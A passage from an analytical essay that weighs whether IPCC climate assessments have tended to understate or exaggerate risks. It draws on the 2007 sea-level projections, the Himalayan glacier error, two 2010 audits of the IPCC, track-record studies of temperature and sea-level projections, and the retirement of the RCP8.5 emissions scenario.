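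The reply answers a charge of concealment well, but it is a poor answer to the charge that readers would be misled, which the authors could have foreseen.

### Would a single author have done better?

If a push for agreement caused the omission, one might expect the participants to remember it. In the conclusions that Curry reprinted, O'Reilly and colleagues report that their interviewees never mentioned pressure to reach a consensus, which is hard to reconcile with "The Limits of Consensus". O'Reilly and colleagues even suggest that the authors may have been right not to force agreement where there was none. This evidence is limited, because the interviews took place after the report had drawn heavy criticism, and people do not always notice that a group is influencing them.

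The consensus procedure did not force Working Group I to leave out a number, since other IPCC teams worked under the same rules and still published their disagreements. The team assessing climate sensitivity, the warming that would follow from a doubling of carbon dioxide, showed the full spread of plausible values with probabilities. Working Group II gave a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution and rated its confidence in it. In its chapter on key vulnerabilities, published in the same assessment, it also singled out the loss of the ice sheets for its magnitude and irreversibility.

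Agreement did matter in a less direct way. In the summary, the authors said they gave no figure because there was "no consensus" on the size of the effect, so they treated agreement as a condition for putting a number in the table. Gregory expected the ice sheets to melt over centuries, while Rahmstorf thought a rise of more than a metre by 2100 was possible. A team that has to satisfy both may find no figure that everyone will accept, even if nobody presses anyone to give way. The constant-flow assumption then stays in the table by default. The IPCC authors conceded a good part of their critics' case when they argued that no consensus could be reached.

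A single author would not have needed anyone's agreement, but the result would have depended on who that author was. Gregory might well have written something close to what the IPCC published. Rahmstorf, a lead author of the same report, wrote something different and told Live Science, in *Climate Report Called Too Rosy Before it's Released*, that the IPCC's projection was "obviously not the full story". James Hansen of NASA went further and thought sea level was likely to rise by more than a metre this century if emissions continued to grow.

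Rahmstorf and Hansen were unusually outspoken, though. Hansen (2007) recalls that a lawyer challenged him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed with him about the metre of sea-level rise. He could not name one on the spot, although he had sensed deep concern in private conversations and emails with the relevant scientists. If glaciologists were reluctant to give high figures even when speaking for themselves, replacing the committee with a randomly chosen glaciologist might have changed very little.

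A cautious author could still have done more with the figures already in the IPCC's own chapter. Its indicative upper limit for Antarctica, 1.5 mm a year, comes to about 0.165 m over 110 years. About 0.035 m of ice flow was already in the total, so the increase is 0.13 m. The chapter also cited a study in which meltwater under the Greenland ice sheet added up to 0.2 m. Added to the top of the published range, these give

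0.59 + 0.13 + 0.20 = 0.92 m

This sum is only an illustration. It assumes that all the terms reach their highest values together and that Antarctica's glaciers speed up at once, and it has no probability attached. But the authors could have used it to say that faster ice flow could raise the upper figure to about 0.9 m, and that still larger values were possible. They would not have needed to agree on how likely such a rise was.

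The IPCC was right not to give a best estimate or a probability, because it had no adequate model and only a short record of observations, and its experts disagreed about what the observations meant. The table is much harder to defend. An IPCC lead author, writing on RealClimate (2010), considered the sea-level projection a far worse failure than the same assessment's notorious mistake about Himalayan glaciers, because it resulted from intensive deliberation by climate experts and not from one author's slip. Many of the people involved, however, told O'Reilly that it had been brave to leave the ice sheets out. But the table did include them, on the assumption that the ice kept moving at its recent speed, and nobody reading the table alone could tell how much higher the range might have been if it had allowed for faster movement.

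## Does the record show that the IPCC understates climate change?

The 2007 omission is a single case, and a general claim about consensus assessments needs evidence of a pattern. In 2013 Brysse and colleagues reviewed comparisons of past projections with later measurements and concluded that climate scientists had underestimated change more often than they had exaggerated it. They called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and attributed it to the values of science. Measurements can show whether projections were too low, but it is much harder to test whether scientific values were the cause.

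### Why scientists might avoid drama

According to Brysse and colleagues, scientists ask for more evidence before accepting an alarming conclusion than before accepting an undramatic one. Scientists value objectivity, restraint and moderation. A forecast that an ice sheet will collapse provokes emotion, which colleagues may treat as a sign of poor judgment. A researcher who wants to seem level-headed therefore has a reason to tone the forecast down, and may do so without noticing.

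A general fear of being wrong, or of straying from the published average, would produce both overestimates and underestimates. Brysse and colleagues suggest that scientists fear raising a false alarm more than missing a danger, which would explain errors in only one direction.

Political attacks could produce the same fear, so Brysse and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in a dispute without political stakes. In the 1980s many palaeontologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs. The palaeontologist Dale Russell wrote in 1982 that a colleague faced with a catastrophic explanation would probably prefer an alternative that satisfied "the principle of minimum astonishment". Geologists had a special reason for this preference, since they had long associated sudden catastrophes with religion and miracles. Brysse and colleagues concede that physicists and chemists,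 who produce much of climate science, do not share that history.

Their main example of the harm a false alarm can do is a NASA warning about Arctic ozone. In January 1992 a NASA research campaign found very high levels of chlorine monoxide above the Arctic, which meant severe ozone loss was possible once sunlight returned. On 3 February NASA issued a press release warning that a major ozone hole could open that spring. But some of the key reactions take place on cloud particles that form only in extreme cold, and the late winter was warmer than expected, so no hole appeared.

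The *Washington Times* accused NASA of raising a false alarm for ideological reasons. A *Wall Street Journal* reporter called the episode a blow to the agency's credibility, and a scientist at another US agency hinted that the work was "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman then said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Nineteen years later, after an unusually long cold spell in the stratosphere, Arctic ozone fell to its lowest recorded level.

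NASA had warned only that a hole could open, and the chemistry behind the warning was sound. The episode is good evidence that scientists can suffer for mentioning a danger that does not occur. It is weaker evidence about assessments, because the warning was a press release and nobody has shown that it caused a later ozone estimate to be too low.

Two of the scientists Brysse interviewed gave more direct testimony. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, said that for many of the IPCC's scenarios, scientists' best guesses were worse than the report's figures. Neil Harris, who contributed to the IPCC's second and third assessments, said that every report had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. But three scientists who helped write the 2007 report defended its treatment of the ice sheets as the best judgment available. The interviews show that some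 insiders believe the bias exists, but they cannot show how common the bias is.

### Four studies with much of the same evidence

For the claim that projections lean low, Brysse and colleagues relied mainly on four earlier studies.

The most influential study, *Recent Climate Observations Compared to Projections* (Rahmstorf, Cazenave and colleagues, 2007), compared the IPCC's 2001 projections with measurements since 1990. Carbon dioxide had followed the projections almost exactly. The world had warmed by 0.33°C in 16 years, in the upper part of the IPCC's range. Satellites showed the sea rising by 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006, while the IPCC's best estimate was less than 2 mm. The researchers cautioned that the period was short and that natural variability could explain much of the gap.

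In 2008 Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, extended the comparison to earlier IPCC reports. As Brysse and colleagues summarise his findings, the sea had risen faster than two of the three earlier reports projected, but more slowly than the central projection in the first report, from 1990. The first report had also projected too much warming, while the next three, taken together, were about right.

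A 2009 report from the US National Academies said that IPCC projections "may have been too conservative". For temperature and sea level it cited the 2007 paper by Rahmstorf and colleagues, so it adds no new evidence on those two measures, but it cited other work on Arctic sea ice, snow and glaciers. The committee took these errors as a sign of how uncertain climate projections are, which is closer to saying that the IPCC's ranges are too narrow than that its projections err in one direction.

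The last of the four, the Copenhagen Diagnosis, was a review of new research, which climate scientists published before the 2009 UN climate summit. Scoop's *Joint Media Release by the Authors of The Copenhagen Diagnosis, 2009* (2009) reports its main sea-level finding, that seas had risen about 80% more over 15 years than the IPCC projected in 2001. The review also found that rain had intensified faster than predicted in already wet places, and that the upper ocean had taken up 50% more heat between 1963 and 2003 than earlier calculations suggested. Global temperature had risen as projected.

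Rahmstorf and Richard Somerville co-wrote both the 2007 paper and the Copenhagen Diagnosis, which Brysse and colleagues describe as an independent analysis by a different group, while acknowledging that the data overlap substantially. On sea level, at least three of the four studies report the same valid finding, that the sea rose faster after 1993 than the IPCC projected in 2001, so it should count only once.

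Some of the other evidence that Brysse and colleagues give does not concern errors in climate science. Carbon dioxide emissions had grown as fast as in the IPCC's high scenarios, but those scenarios depend on assumptions about economies and energy use. IPCC projections had left out the carbon that thawing permafrost could release, and nobody had yet assessed the effect of this omission. The IPCC's claims about hurricanes were close to those of a later panel of ten specialists, and slightly stronger on one point.

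They also did not draw a systematic sample of projections. They used projections that someone had already compared with measurements, and they acknowledged that these were a small part of the total. Researchers have more reason to publish such a comparison after a record melt than after an uneventful decade in which a projection came true. A collection of published comparisons could therefore lean toward underestimates even if projections as a whole did not. It could also lean toward overestimates, since people who doubt the IPCC look for projections that were too high.

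### How the verdict on warming kept changing

Short periods of data were a problem for both sides. *Verification of IPCC Temperature Forecasts 1990, 1995, 2001, and 2007* (Pielke 2008) compared all four sets of IPCC temperature forecasts with the record. The 2007 set started in 2000, so, as Pielke pointed out, it included years that scientists already had observations for. In *Model-data-comparison, Lesson 2*, on RealClimate, Stefan Rahmstorf (2008) objected that the eight years of data in one of Pielke's graphs were too few to establish a trend.

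Rahmstorf's result for temperature soon changed. The Potsdam Institute's *Updated graphs of Rahmstorf et al. (Science 2007)* added data up to 2010, and a few cooler years had brought the trend back to the middle of the projections. Pielke (2013), in *global temperature trends and ipcc*, extended the comparison to 2012 and found that the world had warmed more slowly than the 2001 report projected. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, used data up to 2017 and found no significant difference between observed and projected warming.

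| Last year of data | Source | Warming compared with the IPCC's 2001 projections |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Rahmstorf and colleagues | In the upper part of the range |
| 2010 | Potsdam Institute | Near the centre |
| 2012 | Pielke | 80% of the projected rate |
| 2017 | Hausfather and colleagues | Consistent with the projection |

The same IPCC projection could seem too cautious when checked in 2006 and alarmist when checked in 2012. Pielke's 2013 comparison also showed that observed warming was 91% of the rate projected in the 1995 report but only 47% of the rate projected in the 1990 report.

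Hausfather and colleagues scored past projections most carefully. They searched for early papers that had projected both future temperatures and the carbon dioxide behind them, and added the projections from the first three IPCC reports, for a total of 17 projections made between 1970 and 2001. They called a projection consistent with observations if the 95% interval for the difference between the projected and observed trends included zero.

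Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observed warming. Of the other seven, four projected too much warming and three too little, so the errors show no clear bias in either direction.

They then separated errors about the climate from errors about emissions. Greenhouse gases and other influences change the flow of energy into and out of the planet, and scientists call this change forcing, measured in watts per square metre. A model can respond correctly to forcing and still project the wrong temperature because its authors expected the wrong emissions. To allow for this, the researchers calculated how much each model warmed per unit of forcing and scaled it to a doubling of carbon dioxide, which adds about 3.7 watts per square metre:

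implied warming = 3.7 × (change in temperature) / (change in forcing)

Suppose a model projects 0.3°C of warming a decade, with forcing growing by 0.6 watts per square metre. Its implied warming is 3.7 × 0.3 / 0.6 = 1.85°C. If the real world then warms by 0.2°C a decade while forcing grows by 0.4, the implied warming is also 1.85°C. The projection was 50% too high because forcing grew more slowly than assumed, but the model was right about how much warming a given increase in forcing produces.

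By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The 1990 IPCC report projected too much warming mostly because forcing in its scenario grew 55% faster than actual forcing. Hausfather and colleagues found no evidence that the models they tested had systematically overestimated or underestimated warming.

Their result is strong evidence about climate models but weaker evidence about the IPCC. Only three of the 17 projections came from IPCC reports, and three others were scenarios from one 1988 paper. The test is also easier to pass over a short period, when the margins of error are wide. They left the 2007 report out of the main analysis because ten years of data was too little. Governments that read the 1990 report saw the uncorrected projection, so the report's emissions assumptions matter when judging whether it was too alarming.

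The latest data could again change the assessment of past temperature projections. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster 2026) puts human-caused warming at 1.37°C in 2025 and the recent rate at 0.27°C a decade. The planet's energy imbalance, the gap between the energy it absorbs and the energy it gives off, has grown faster than expected. Researchers are investigating several possible reasons, including measurement errors, changes in clouds and a climate that is more sensitive than they thought. If the climate is more sensitive, the projections may look less accurate than they did in 2017.

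### Did scientists get climate change "so wrong"?

In November 2019, the *New York Times* published a much broader version of the complaint, Eugene Linden's "How Scientists Got Climate Change So Wrong", which argued that scientists had underestimated the problem for decades. Brysse and colleagues had written that they knew of no case in which environmentalists or the political left attacked scientists for too little drama in the way the right had attacked NASA. Linden's article was at least a prominent criticism of scientists for too little drama.

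Several climate researchers reviewed Linden's op-ed for Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*. Linden had written that the IPCC's 1990 report expected climate change to arrive "at a stately pace". Alexis Berg of Harvard quoted the report's projection of about 0.3°C of warming a decade (range 0.2 to 0.5°C) if emissions continued unchecked. The IPCC had described that rate as faster than any in the past 10,000 years. Linden had also written that the IPCC considered the Antarctic ice sheets stable. The 1990 report called West Antarctica a "special concern", although it described a major outflow of ice within a century as unlikely.

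The reviewers accepted some of the article's claims. Berg agreed that Arctic sea ice and the polar ice sheets were melting faster than first predicted, because scientists who knew little about those systems had made very cautious predictions. Lauren Simkins, a geologist at the University of Virginia, found the science in the article largely accurate but denied that the IPCC was underestimating sea-level rise on purpose. That is consistent with Brysse and colleagues' hypothesis, which is about an unintended bias.

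The reviewers objected mainly to Linden's selection of evidence. He had presented a real weakness in predictions about ice as a failure of climate science as a whole. Victor Venema of the University of Bonn also questioned Linden's claim that underestimation had been enormously costly. Linden gave no evidence separating this cost from the cost of governments' failure to act on the warnings they already had.

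### Sea level after thirty years

In 2025, Torbjörn Törnqvist, Sönke Dangendorf and colleagues compared the sea-level projection in the IPCC's second report, from 1996, with three decades of satellite measurements. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* summarises their results. The IPCC's most likely projection for the next 30 years was a rise of almost 8 cm, and the actual rise was about 9 cm.

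That is a good forecast, and Törnqvist was "quite amazed" by it. But the IPCC had underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm. Since the total was only about 1 cm too low, its estimates of the other contributions must together have been too high.

| Part of the projection | Approximate error |
|---|---|
| Ice sheets | More than 2 cm too low |
| Everything else combined | About 1 cm too high |
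| Total | About 1 cm too low |

The error in the ice-sheet projections is large relative to the ice sheets' actual contribution to sea level. According to the print version of the university's release (Plaisance 2025, *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*), Greenland added nearly 2 cm to sea level over the period. In the mid-1990s, scientists knew little about how warm seawater could destabilise parts of the Antarctic ice sheet from below. They also underestimated how fast Greenland's glaciers would flow into the sea.

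The two errors may not continue to offset each other. Suppose that over a longer period the ice-sheet shortfall grows from 2 cm to 10 cm while the excess elsewhere grows from 1 cm to 2 cm. The projection would go from 1 cm too low to 8 cm too low, and an earlier check of the total alone would not have revealed this risk.

*Comparing climate projections to observations up to 2011* (Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave, 2012) found that the sea had risen by 3.2 mm a year since 1993, about 60% faster than the best estimate of 2.0 mm in the IPCC's 2001 report. The central estimate in the 1996 report averaged about 2.6 mm a year over 30 years. The periods differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the 2001 report was less accurate and that the size of the IPCC's error depends a good deal on which report one checks.

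Neglecting ice sheets also cannot account for the whole discrepancy in the 2001 projections. Rahmstorf and colleagues (2007) attributed most of the rapid rise to expanding seawater and to glaciers outside the polar regions. The ice sheets' contribution had been small up to then, though it was growing quickly.

The rate of sea-level rise is the most useful check so far on the 2007 report. The report's six central projections averaged 34 cm of rise between 2000 and 2100, according to Rahmstorf and colleagues. All six included some acceleration, but they started from a rate well below the one satellites had measured. Forster puts the rate for 2018 to 2025 at 3.84 mm a year, with a range of 3.01 to 4.67. At 3.84 mm a year, the sea would rise 38 cm in a century, so even without further acceleration it would exceed the average central projection.

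Eight years is a short period, and sea level varies from year to year. It rose by only 0.4 mm from 2024 to 2025, after a shift to weak La Niña conditions in the Pacific changed rainfall patterns. Longer averages show the acceleration more reliably. Forster gives an average rise of 1.69 mm a year for 1976 to 1995, 3.37 for 1996 to 2015 and 3.67 for 2006 to 2025.

Regional sea-level projections compare more favourably with observations. In *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, Camargo filtered out most of the natural variability and found that observations fell within the projections' 90% range over 96% of the ocean's area. The ranges were therefore not obviously too narrow, although sea levels in neighbouring areas rise and fall together, so those areas are not independent tests. The projected contribution from added water, including melted ice, tended to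 be too high, which is the opposite of what the least-drama hypothesis predicts.

### What happened to the sea ice

Arctic sea ice is one of the clearest cases of underestimation. The area of summer melt from 2007 to 2009 was about 40% greater than the average projection in the IPCC's 2007 report, according to the Potsdam Institute's *Climate Scientists make 'Copenhagen Diagnosis'*. Summer ice in 2007 was well below the IPCC's worst-case projection.

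That collapse was partly the result of one bad year. The ice recovered somewhat in the following summers but stayed close to or below its downward trend, then hit another record low in 2012. OA-ICC's *State of the global climate 2025* (2026) reports that Arctic ice has declined in all seasons since satellite measurements began in 1979, and that its annual maximum in 2025 was the lowest or second lowest on record.

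Judging climate projections too soon can be misleading, as Antarctic sea ice shows. The ice grew slightly until 2015 and then shrank considerably, and the four lowest minimums on record have all come in the past four years. A projection of Antarctic decline would have seemed wrong in 2015 but might well have seemed right in 2025.

### Why the errors are mostly about ice

Hausfather and colleagues found that temperature projections had no consistent tendency to run too high or too low, and the IPCC's first report projected too much warming. If restraint had shaped every projection, temperature projections should have been too low as well, because global warming is the main result of climate science and scientists who feared sounding alarmist would have had strong reason to understate it. The clearest underestimates involve ice, which scientists understood less well and whose behaviour their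 models did not fully represent.

This fits a simpler explanation than least drama. The projections were too low because the models lacked processes that speed up ice loss. If the missing processes had mostly slowed the loss, the projections would have been too high. Brysse and colleagues mention a related possibility, that predictions lag behind because the climate responds nonlinearly to warming.

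A narrower version of their hypothesis could still be true. Temperature projections come more or less directly from models, which leaves authors little room to tone them down. For ice sheets, authors had to decide what to do when the models failed, and a preference for undramatic answers could have affected their choice. The 2007 decision to assume that recent ice flow would stay constant is consistent with this. But the people who made that decision explain it differently, and a single case is weak evidence for a general claim about how scientists behave.

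### Why thirty years of data reveal so little about a 5% risk

All these comparisons test central estimates or, at best, ordinary ranges. Critics of consensus assessments worry mostly about tail risks, which such a record can barely test.

Return to the coastal town with the 83-centimetre wall. One assessor puts the chance that the sea will top it by 2100 at 5%, and another puts it at 20%. The century ends and the wall has held. The first assessor had given this outcome a 95% chance and the second had given it 80%, so both expected it. A resident who began with no preference between them should now believe the first with a probability of

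0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%

After a hundred years in which the sea never topped the wall, the resident's confidence that the first assessor was right has risen from 50% to 54%. If the sea had topped the wall, the probability that the second assessor was right would have been 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 80%, leaving a 20% chance that the first assessor was right and the town was unlucky.

More forecasts would help, but if 5% is the true figure, it takes about thirty independent forecasts of this kind, on average, before the evidence favours the first assessor by 20 to 1. Insurers can collect that many cases because there are thousands of houses that might burn down in any year. Successive IPCC reports don't provide independent cases, because they project the same global sea level over the same century.

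The track record provides some evidence about the tails. If the central estimate is too low, the estimated chance of an extreme rise is usually too low as well. The shortfall in the 2001 and 2007 sea-level projections is therefore a reason to suspect that their upper ends were also too low. Rahmstorf and colleagues found that only the high group of the 2007 projections, with a rise of 37 to 60 cm over the century, matched the observed rate.

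But they warned against treating 60 cm as the new upper limit. The IPCC had used 23 climate models, and 5% of 23 is about one, so the 95th percentile depended on very few models. A model at the top of the range might also match the observed sea level for the wrong reason, such as exaggerating past warming.

One version of the 2007 projections includes growing ice flow, and its high group runs from 46 to 78 cm. Rahmstorf and colleagues found that the versions with and without this growth matched the measurements equally well, because they differ substantially only in the future. The tops of their ranges are 18 cm apart, but nobody could have chosen between them in 2012 from how well they had matched the measurements so far.

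More years of data will distinguish between some of these projections, but the sea responds slowly. *Sea Level Emulator Intercomparison Project (SLEIP) Phase 1* (Nauels, Möller and colleagues, 2026) describes the acceleration seen so far as only the early response of a system that changes much more slowly than the air. It compares simplified sea-level models based on observations, the results of more detailed models, or both. Under a scenario often used to represent current climate policies, the models together project a rise of about 1 to 11 metres by 2300. The Antarctic ice sheet is the largest source of uncertainty.

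## Has the IPCC also erred toward alarm?

The IPCC's best-known exaggeration, like its clearest underestimates, concerns ice. The 2007 assessment that left faster ice flow out of its sea-level range also included a claim that Himalayan glaciers would very probably vanish by 2035 if warming continued. If assessments lean toward reassurance, authors and reviewers ought to catch alarming mistakes like this one.

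### Glaciers gone by 2035

The claim appeared in the Asia chapter of Working Group II's volume on impacts. In the next sentence, the authors wrote that the glaciers' area would probably shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year.

*Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation* (Cogley et al., 2010) traced both sentences. The IPCC had relied on a report by the conservation group WWF, which had relied on a 1999 news story about an unpublished study. That study gives no date for the glaciers' disappearance. The second sentence seems to come from a 1996 estimate for glaciers worldwide, which put the year at 2350. To vanish by 2035, the Himalayan glaciers would have had to lose ice 25 times as fast as they did between 1960 and 1999.

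Converting the units would have exposed the error in the second sentence. The same section of the chapter began by correctly giving the glaciers' area as about three million hectares, which is 30,000 square kilometres, or about a seventeenth of the figure a few lines later.

The United Nations and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to audit the IPCC's procedures. Its report, *Climate change assessments* (2010), describes how the text passed review. The Asia chapter drew more than 1,500 comments on its two drafts, but none of the six experts who reviewed the glacier section in the first draft criticised it. On the second draft, David Saltz of Ben Gurion University noticed the contradiction: "100,000? You just said it will disappear." The authors noted that they had "missed to clarify this one". Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University doubted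 that the claim held for the large Karakoram glaciers in the west, and named papers suggesting that some were growing. The authors replied that they could not obtain the papers, and left the text unchanged. The review editors should have made the authors address both comments, but did not.

The Indian government did better, calling the conclusion in the draft Summary for Policymakers "very drastic" and asking for a reference or a deletion. The authors reworded the passage, and the date did not appear in the final summary, although part of the paragraph survived in the volume's longer Technical Summary. In this case, a government helped keep a mistake out at the stage where critics often suspect governments of weakening the science.

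The IPCC (2010) expressed regret on 20 January 2010, almost three years after the report came out. It admitted that the authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence, but it defended the Synthesis Report's broader conclusion about shrinking glaciers and water supplies. The statement did not quote the claim. MIT Technology Review's *Climate change authority admits mistake* (2010) reports that Christopher Field, who by then led Working Group II, confirmed that the claim concerned the year 2035.

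The IPCC's glacier specialists had not made this mistake. RealClimate noted that Working Group I's volume had a sound 45-page chapter on snow and ice, and that Georg Kaser, who helped write it, was the first to discover the error in the other volume. The IPCC's division of work left the exaggerated glacier claim standing. It had also made it harder to bring together the evidence on ice sheets, which helped keep a sea-level figure low.

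### What the auditors found in the impact volume

The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency (PBL) carried out the other audit of 2010 at the Dutch government's request and published it in July, before the InterAcademy Council had finished its own. For *Assessing an IPCC assessment* (2010), PBL checked 32 statements about regional impacts in the summary of the Synthesis Report and looked for errors in the eight regional chapters behind them. PBL had some ties to the IPCC. It had hosted the staff of another IPCC working group and had supplied one of the errors itself.

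The 32 statements held up fairly well. PBL found a mistake in only one: the number of Africans whom climate change would expose to greater water stress by 2020 should have been 90 to 220 million, not 75 to 250 million. In the chapters, the errors that PBL considered major were these:

| What the chapter stated | What the evidence supported |
|---|---|
| Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035 | No date |
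| 55% of the Netherlands is below sea level | 26% is below sea level, and another 29% is at risk from river floods |
| Changes in wind and turbulence could cut the productivity of a West African fishery by 50 to 60% | Extreme wind and turbulence could become 50 to 60% less frequent, with unquantified effects on anchovies |

All three exaggerate the danger. PBL also listed six minor factual errors. Three of those exaggerate harm, one slightly understates past warming, and two do not clearly err in either direction.

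That looks like directional bias, but the sample is small and was not collected neutrally. The first two errors in the table were already public when PBL started work, and publicity about the first had led a Dutch journalist to the second. Of the other five errors, four lean toward alarm and one leans away. If errors were equally likely to lean either way, at least four out of five would lean toward alarm about one time in five.

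More importantly, PBL found that the IPCC authors took a "risk-oriented" approach to choosing what to summarise. They picked out mostly negative impacts and often left out other causes of a problem, even larger ones. For example, one study projected that 1.5 to 2 billion more people would live in water-stressed river basins by 2025 than in 1995 even without climate change, mainly because of population growth. They also often gave only the upper end of a range, as when they wrote that some mountain areas of Europe could lose "up to 60%" of their species by 2080.

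The chapter on Australia and New Zealand identified six key risks and four key benefits, but the summary table listed many risks and one benefit. The authors also left out a likely gain in forest growth in northern Asia, partly because they had only medium confidence in it.

Martin Parry, who had co-chaired Working Group II, defended these choices to PBL. Parry argued that societies are adapted to their current climate, so most change does them some harm, and that people tend to take advantage of benefits without government help but need policy to protect them from harm. That is a reasonable way to choose what a minister should read first. PBL agreed that a focus on risk was appropriate, even necessary, but thought the IPCC should have told readers about it and also summarised the full range of impacts, including the good ones.

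Critics of consensus conservatism want assessments to give bad outcomes more prominence, as Working Group II did in 2007. Its summaries had a flaw that mirrors the sea-level table's, because a reader who sees only "up to 60%" cannot tell how low the loss might be.

One summary statement was poorly sourced as well as one-sided. The IPCC wrote that yields from rain-fed farming in some African countries could fall by "up to 50%" by 2020. PBL could not trace the claim to its original source, and found that the authors had added it after the second draft, too late for expert review. It apparently began as a projection for cereal harvests in dry years in Morocco. Because the claim passed through every later stage and reached the IPCC's most widely read summary, it was a more serious failure of review than the Himalayan date.

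The InterAcademy Council focused on how certain the authors claimed to be. Working Group II had attached "high confidence" to the African harvest claim and to others that depended on a handful of unpublished studies. It had also rated statements too vague to test. For example, it had "very high confidence" that nearly all European regions would suffer from "some future impacts of climate change", which is nearly certain to be true but of almost no use to planners. The Council recommended that authors state probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with enough evidence behind them.

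Neither audit overturned the IPCC's main conclusions. PBL found that they still stood, and that unchecked warming posed substantial risks to most of the world.

### The scenario that became "business as usual"

Climate projections also depend on how much greenhouse gas people will emit. RCP8.5, a scenario researchers developed in 2011, assumed very high emissions, and its successor, SSP5-8.5, served the same purpose in the IPCC's Sixth Assessment. The 8.5 in both names is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. In RCP8.5, carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold, with people turning coal into vehicle fuel when oil runs short.

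Hausfather, Peters and Forster explain in *On the death of RCP8.5* (2026) that RCP8.5 was at around the 90th percentile of the baseline scenarios then available, which assumed no further effort to limit climate change. It did not seem far-fetched at the time, because global emissions had risen by 30% in a decade and clean energy was expensive. But other baselines had much lower emissions, and RCP8.5 was meant as a worst case.

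Many people nevertheless treated it as the expected future. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (PCIC, 2021) noted that scientific and popular writers had widely described it as "business as usual". Hausfather and colleagues partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who built the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them.

The IPCC's wording was more careful than much of what others wrote. Its 2014 Synthesis Report put scenarios without additional climate policy between RCP6.0 and RCP8.5, which makes RCP8.5 the top of a range. In the first chapter of the Sixth Assessment's physical science volume, the IPCC noted that changes in the energy sector had made such high emissions unlikely. But IPCC reports continued to display results for the scenario prominently and did not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

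In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for RCP8.5. *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (Hausfather and Peters, 2020) asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. *Distorting the view of our climate future* (Pielke and Ritchie, 2021) went further and argued that IPCC assessments and the research behind them had misused scenarios for more than a decade. It also objected to studies that compare RCP8.5 with a low scenario and credit the whole difference to climate policy, because the two scenarios assume different populations and economies.

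The replies made different points. Michael Mann, a climate scientist, noted in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020) that a newspaper column dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts had relied heavily on an earlier piece by Hausfather that made a similar argument. His complaint is about how others used the argument, and it doesn't make RCP8.5 any more likely. In *BAU wow wow* (2020), Gavin Schmidt was happy to drop the term "business as usual", as the previous IPCC report had already suggested, but thought the change "not very substantive".

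Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy defended the scenario itself in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020). They reported that RCP8.5 matched total emissions so far to within 1%, and was also the best match to mid-century under current and stated policies. The match so far is weak evidence about 2100, because the scenarios had barely begun to diverge. The mid-century match is a better reason to use RCP8.5 for planning over the next few decades, though it depends on emissions forecasts that critics disputed.

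### A lower ceiling for the next assessment

Climate modellers have now lowered the top of their range of emissions scenarios. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) set out seven scenarios for the model runs that will inform the IPCC's Seventh Assessment. They judge that the emission levels of SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible", citing the cost of renewable energy, climate policy and recent emissions. Their new High scenario assumes that governments roll back climate policies and clean energy spreads more slowly.

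Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the highest scenario of each generation through one simplified climate model:

| Highest scenario | IPCC assessment | Warming by 2100 (central estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| A1FI | Fourth, 2007 | 4.6°C |
| RCP8.5 | Fifth, 2013–14 | 4.9°C |
| SSP5-8.5 | Sixth, 2021–23 | 4.6°C |
| High | Seventh, in preparation | 3.3°C |

Continuing current policies would lead to about 2.9°C of warming, roughly 1.7°C less than SSP5-8.5. Hausfather attributes only about 0.7°C of that gap to real progress on policy and technology. The rest exists because SSP5-8.5 was never a likely future, so crediting the whole gap to progress overstates that progress by a factor of almost two and a half.

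The first row of the table matters for the sea-level dispute because the 0.59 m figure comes from that row's scenario, A1FI. The 2007 report also had a middle scenario, A1B, with about as much warming as the new High scenario and a sea-level range that ended at 0.48 m. In hindsight, using a very high emissions path raised the headline figure by about 11 centimetres, while leaving out growing ice flow lowered it by 10 to 20 centimetres. The two effects roughly offset each other, but that does not justify either choice.

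Researchers organising model experiments, not the IPCC, retired RCP8.5, which was not a forecast. Eos' *Why the IPCC seems poised to eliminate its most extreme emissions scenario* quotes President Trump's mistaken response that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. Pielke argues in *RCP8.5 Is Officially Dead* that tens of thousands of papers rest on scenarios that "describe impossible futures". He is right that the scenarios were widely used, but a paper that uses a high scenario to see how ice or crops respond to strong warming has not necessarily misused it. In *The Retreat Continues* (2026), he also counts a lower scenario, SSP3-7.0, among those declared implausible. Van Vuuren and colleagues apply that word only to the emission levels of SSP5-8.5, although their new range also stops short of SSP3-7.0.

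They also call plausibility a subjective judgment, assign no probabilities and accept that emissions could fall outside their range. A lower emissions ceiling does not rule out severe warming either. Hausfather puts the 95th percentile of warming in 2100 at 4.4°C under the High scenario. Under current policies, there is a one-in-four chance of passing 4°C by 2150. As Hausfather and colleagues point out, the IPCC's Sixth Assessment raised its estimates of the risk at any given level of warming, so a cooler scenario does not reduce expected damage proportionally.

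### Models that warmed too much

Some of the climate models built for the Sixth Assessment were too sensitive to carbon dioxide. Across the full set of models, doubling its concentration eventually warmed the simulated planet by 1.8 to 5.6°C, with several models above 5°C. Some of the "hot" models also simulated more warming in recent decades than thermometers had recorded.

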